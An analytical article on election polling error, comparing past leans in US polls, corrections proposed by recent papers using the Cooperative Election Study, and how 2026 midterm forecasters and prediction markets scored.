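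These estimates assume that opinion did not change after the last polls. Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, warn that the usual models of polling error are extremely sensitive to the time between the poll and the vote. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found little difference in their own data between polls taken a month before the election and a week before, so changing opinion is unlikely to be the main source of the errors they measured.

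### Which way the polls leaned

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that polls between 1998 and 2014 tended to err in the same direction within any one race. Across all the races and years, the errors averaged close to zero and favoured neither party.

According to Morris, American polls underestimated Democrats overall in 2026 for the first time since 2012. In between, they overestimated Democrats in the 2014 midterms and in all three presidential elections in which Donald Trump ran, and leaned little either way in the 2018 and 2022 midterms.

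A simple test is to subtract the lean in one cycle's polls from the next cycle's polls. The leans below come from different sets of races, so their sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Cycle | Average lean of the polls, on the margin | Effect of subtracting the previous cycle's lean |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Too Democratic | Worse, because the 2012 polls were too Republican |
| 2016 | Too Democratic by about 3 | Better |
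| 2018 | Small | Worse |
| 2020 | Too Democratic by about 4 | Little change |
| 2022 | Small | Worse |
| 2024 | Too Democratic by 2.7 | Little change |
| 2026 | Too Republican by 3.5 | Worse, with an error of about 6.2 |

The correction would have helped once in seven elections and hurt four times. A forecaster could argue that midterms and presidential elections attract different voters, so each should be compared only with elections of the same type. Carrying the lean from one presidential election to the next would have cut the 2020 error from about 4 points to 1, and the 2024 error from 2.7 points to a little over 1 in the other direction. But it would have made the 2016 error worse, and both elections it improved had Trump on the ballot. Seven elections are also very few, and if the polls had been too Democratic again in 2026, the record would have seemed to show a reliable pattern.

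There is good reason to expect a known lean to disappear, because pollsters have a strong motive to notice and remove it, as Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out. By 2026 most national polls weighted on party or past vote, largely because of the misses under Trump, and Rothschild asks whether those corrections helped cause the new miss. A forecaster who subtracts the old lean from polls that have already been corrected for it corrects for the same error twice.

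In 2026, evidence from the current campaign was more useful than the previous polling error. By September Morris was warning that polls might be underestimating Democrats. The same month, Brookings' *Democrats on track to outperform 2026 House forecasts* (2026) rejected polling bias as a reason to doubt a Democratic wave and predicted a gain of 25 to 30 House seats. Democrats gained 40 to 45. Both got the direction right, but people make such arguments in every campaign, and the wrong ones attract less attention afterwards. On the eve of the vote, the common worry was still that polls would underestimate Republicans again.

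### How forecasters adjust polls

Most forecasters make smaller adjustments before they consider an overall bias. To turn polls of registered voters into estimates for likely voters, they can compare the two figures from firms that publish both. If the likely-voter figures are on average 1 point better for Democrats, they move every registered-voter poll 1 point toward Democrats. Using the current year's difference avoids relying on the old Republican turnout advantage, which Silver warned had become unreliable, but it still passes on any mistake in the firms' turnout models. In Marist's October poll of Maine, the likely-voter screen moved the estimates for both races in the wrong direction.

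Forecasters also adjust for each pollster's lean, or house effect, by measuring how far its results usually are from those of other firms polling at the same time. This makes it more reliable to compare a new poll with an old one from a different firm. But because the adjustment only compares pollsters with one another, it can't correct an error they all share. For example, if every firm's results are 5 points too Republican, each firm has a house effect of zero.

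Adjusting for a pollster's lean can also pull the best poll towards the worst ones. AtlasIntel's final national House poll was about 5 points better for Democrats than the Silver Bulletin average, and close to the result. A forecaster who treated the whole gap as AtlasIntel's lean would have made the poll less accurate by removing those 5 points. The firm's earlier record would not have helped, because in the 2025 race for governor of New Jersey it had been 2 points less favourable to the Democrat than the polling average.

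A third adjustment widens the range around the estimate without changing the estimate itself. On 3 August 2026, FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026), from the forecasting site where Morris works, put the Democrats' lead in the House vote at 7 points, plus or minus 5. It gave them 211 to 253 House seats and 47 to 55 Senate seats, assuming the usual predictors would be about as accurate as in the past. They won the House vote by about 14 points and took 255 to 260 seats, both above the forecast ranges. AllSides' *What the Polls Missed about the Midterms* (2026) lists eight Senate seats that flipped to the Democrats. If they lost none of their own, they have 55, the top of the forecast range.

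All three figures rose with the same national vote, so they amount to one surprise and don't prove that the range was too narrow. To judge the range fairly, a forecaster needs results from many elections. FiftyPlusOne ran its model on every federal election from 2012 to 2024, each time using only the information available then. Silver Bulletin trains its model of House, Senate and governors' races on both midterm and presidential years. Pooling elections like this makes sense for estimating the size of errors, which has been fairly stable, but it would be a poor way to estimate a lean that differs between midterms and presidential years.

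### A correlation carried from 2016 to 2024

Two recent papers evaluate more ambitious corrections. Both use the Cooperative Election Study, whose samples contain too few Trump voters, to test whether the shortage in one election predicts the shortage in a later one.

Chooi starts from an identity that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018. It splits a survey's error into three factors:

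survey share − true share = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The first factor, ρ, is the correlation across the whole electorate between answering the survey and supporting the candidate. It is zero if supporters and opponents are equally likely to answer. The second depends on f, the fraction of the electorate in the sample. The third, σ, is the standard deviation of the vote. For a candidate with a true share p, σ is √(p(1 − p)), or about 0.5 in a close race. The equation is an identity, and everything in it except ρ is known after the election, so a researcher can then solve for ρ.

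In Pennsylvania in 2024, the survey had 2,503 respondents and 7.03 million people voted, so f is 0.000356 and √((1 − f)/f) is 53. The average ρ for Trump across the states was −0.0044 among all respondents. Since 0.0044 × 53 × 0.5 is 0.117, the survey would understate Trump's share by almost 12 points. A gap of that size would arise if Trump's supporters were about 0.6 times as likely to respond as everyone else.

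Reducing the error with a larger sample would be very expensive. Chooi calculates that the Pennsylvania interviews measured Trump's share about as accurately as a random sample of 18 people would have. To match a random sample of 1,000, the survey would need about 130,000 respondents in that state alone.

Chooi's correction takes ρ from the 2016 survey, estimates f from each state's 2016 turnout, and subtracts the resulting error from the 2024 figure. This adds about 12 points to Trump's share in Pennsylvania. Across the states, the typical error in his share fell from 13 points to 5, about the same as the uncorrected error in Harris's share.

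The method worked because the correlation ρ barely changed. Meng had found a value of −0.0045 for Trump in 2016. Chooi warns that ρ may shift in future elections, especially if the survey changes how it samples.

The correlation also reflects more than non-response, because the uncorrected sample included non-voters and people who named neither main candidate. A correction can work even if forecasters don't know which of these problems it is correcting, but then they can't tell in advance when it will stop working.

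### A correction fitted on 2020 and tested on 2024

Metrick and Wang (2026), in *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, study 436 congressional districts, including Washington, D.C. They use only respondents whom voter files confirm as voters, 26,951 in 2020 and 22,061 in 2024. The median district has 62 of these respondents in 2020 and 50 in 2024, too few to use directly. They therefore use multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which estimates how each demographic type votes, then averages those estimates, weighting each type by its share of the district's expected voters.

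Even with MRP, the 2020 estimates were 16 points too low for Republicans on average. Republican voters had about 0.6 times the odds of Democratic voters of appearing among respondents, so in an evenly divided district the raw sample would be 37.5% Republican. The survey's weights would raise that to 45.4%, closing about 62% of the gap to an even split on the log-odds scale.

Metrick and Wang then looked for a formula that would have fixed 2020:

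logit(corrected share) = (logit(estimated share) − b) / (1 − λ)

The number b shifts every district's estimate towards the Republicans, and λ spreads the estimates apart, because MRP pulls them too close together. The 2020 results gave b = −0.752 and λ = 0.275. With these values, an estimated Republican share of 10% becomes 12%, 30% becomes 47%, and 40% becomes 62%. A version that shifts and stretches the percentages themselves was also tried.

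They applied both versions to 2024 without changing the numbers:

| | Percentage version | Log-odds version |
|---|---|---|
| Results inside the 95% band | 91.5% | 98.2% |
| Results above the band | 37 | 7 |
| Results below the band | 0 | 1 |
| Typical error on the Republican share | 5.8 points | 4.1 points |

This is a strong result for a survey that was initially off by 16 points or more, but 98.2% coverage is easier to reach with wide bands. In New York's 3rd district, the band ran from 30% to 51%, and the Republican share still fell outside it, at 52%. A forecaster who ignored the survey and assumed that each district would vote as it did in 2020 would probably have done about as well, since the median swing between the two elections was 2.2 points in the districts whose results fell inside the bands. The correction is valuable mainly because it makes a very biased survey usable, which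 matters more for questions that have no previous result to copy.

Simple corrections carried over from one election to another better than detailed ones. In 2020 the corrected estimates were too Republican in heavily Hispanic districts, but this pattern was less than a quarter as strong in 2024. Adjusting for each district's Black population did worse than the simple formula, because the adjustment was based on a pattern that appeared in 2024 but not in 2020. Metrick and Wang had decided in advance to check for this, so they did not adopt an adjustment that fitted only one election.

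Their paper also shows that the bias can change direction. When statisticians fitted a similar model to CBS telephone polls from 1988, they found a bias opposite to the one in 2020. In an evenly divided state, 53.4% of respondents would have supported the Republican, George H. W. Bush.

### The same corrections in 2026

The simplest correction, subtracting a past polling error from the published averages, would have made the forecast less accurate. The final polls gave Democrats an 8.9-point lead. Subtracting the 2.7-point Democratic lean of 2024 gives a forecast of 6.2, almost 8 points short of the result. Subtracting the 4-point lean of 2020 gives 4.9, which is 9 points short.

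Neither paper proposes this. Both correct samples that have not yet been weighted to past votes. Such samples may well have had too few Republicans again in 2026, since Keeter found Democratic supporters more willing to take surveys. If so, the old corrections would have moved the estimates in the right direction, but could still have moved them too far. To find out whether they did, and by how much, researchers would need to match the 2026 survey with voting records and results.

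The papers show that even a small change in ρ matters. In a survey the size of Chooi's Pennsylvania sample, moving ρ by 0.001 moves a candidate's share by 2.65 points and the margin by more than 5, which is as large as the whole national miss of 2026. Chooi found a ρ for Trump of −0.0030 among confirmed voters and −0.0044 among all respondents, so changing who counts as the electorate was enough to move ρ by 0.0014.

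Metrick and Wang's correction drifted even in the test it passed. The bias in the Republican share rose by 1.7 points between 2020 and 2024, which is 3.4 points on the margin, about as large as the average miss in 2026. Removing a 16-point bias and leaving a drift of 1.7 points greatly improves an unweighted survey. But an average of weighted polls is normally within 3 points on the margin, so a drift of that size could cancel the gain.

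Abstention is another reason to doubt that a correction from a presidential year will work in a midterm. Suppose the Trump voters who avoid surveys are mostly people who vote only when Trump is on the ballot. Polls miss them in both kinds of election, but in a midterm they don't vote either. A correction fitted on 2024 would wrongly add them to the midterm electorate. This explanation fits the small leans of the 2018 and 2022 polls, though a few elections are not enough to confirm it.

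### How the probability forecasts did

Forecasting models use polls, past errors and other information to estimate the probability that a party wins. Morris compared the final probabilities for the 2026 midterms, including those from Polymarket and Kalshi, prediction markets where people bet on the outcome.

| Forecaster | Democrats win the House | Democrats win the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
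| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist | about 93% | about 50% |
| VoteHub | 89% | roughly 52–64% |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | roughly 52–64% |

Democrats won both chambers. The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25. For the House, FiftyPlusOne scored 0.0003 and Decision Desk HQ 0.026. For the Senate, Silver Bulletin scored best with 0.032, and The Economist, VoteHub and Decision Desk HQ scored between 0.13 and 0.23.

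With a single outcome, the forecaster most confident in the winner scores best, so one who had called a Democratic House certain would have beaten them all. Morris also reports that FiftyPlusOne's forecast of control of Congress beat Kalshi's on all 95 days from 1 August, but all 95 comparisons are scored against the same two results.

For individual races, Morris ranks FiftyPlusOne second to Silver Bulletin among eight forecasters and the markets on six measures of accuracy. Morris (2026) reports in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* that the newspaper's own comparison put the site first. This outside check matters because Morris built the FiftyPlusOne model. But the polls erred towards the Republicans nearly everywhere, so a forecaster who leaned towards the Democrats for any reason gained in almost every close race at once. The same lean would have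 hurt in 2016, 2020 and 2024.

Most of the disagreement about the House could have come from different assumptions about the size of polling errors. Fisher (2026), in *US midterms 2026*, written on election day, reports that FiftyPlusOne and ElectIt, a forecasting team from Harvard and Caltech, both estimated that Democrats needed to win the national vote by about 4 points to take half the seats. With a lead of 8.9 points in the polls, they had 4.9 points to spare. If polling errors follow a normal curve, the chance of winning depends on their typical size:

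| Assumed typical error on the margin (standard deviation) | Chance that Democrats win the House | Chance of a miss of 5.1 points or more, in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 points | 98% | 3% |
| 3.5 | 92% | 15% |
| 4.9 | 84% | 30% |

Real models use far more information, so these are not the forecasters' actual assumptions. The middle row matches the average miss of 2.8 points that Morris found for elections since 1998. If that average holds, a miss as large as the one in 2026 should occur about one time in seven. A forecaster who reached 98% only by assuming errors of 2.4 points would have thought such a miss very unlikely, but would still have received the best score for the House.

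The score was so good because of the direction of the polling error. If the polls had missed by the same 5 points in the other direction, Democrats would have won the national vote by about 4 points and the two parties would have had nearly equal chances of controlling the House.
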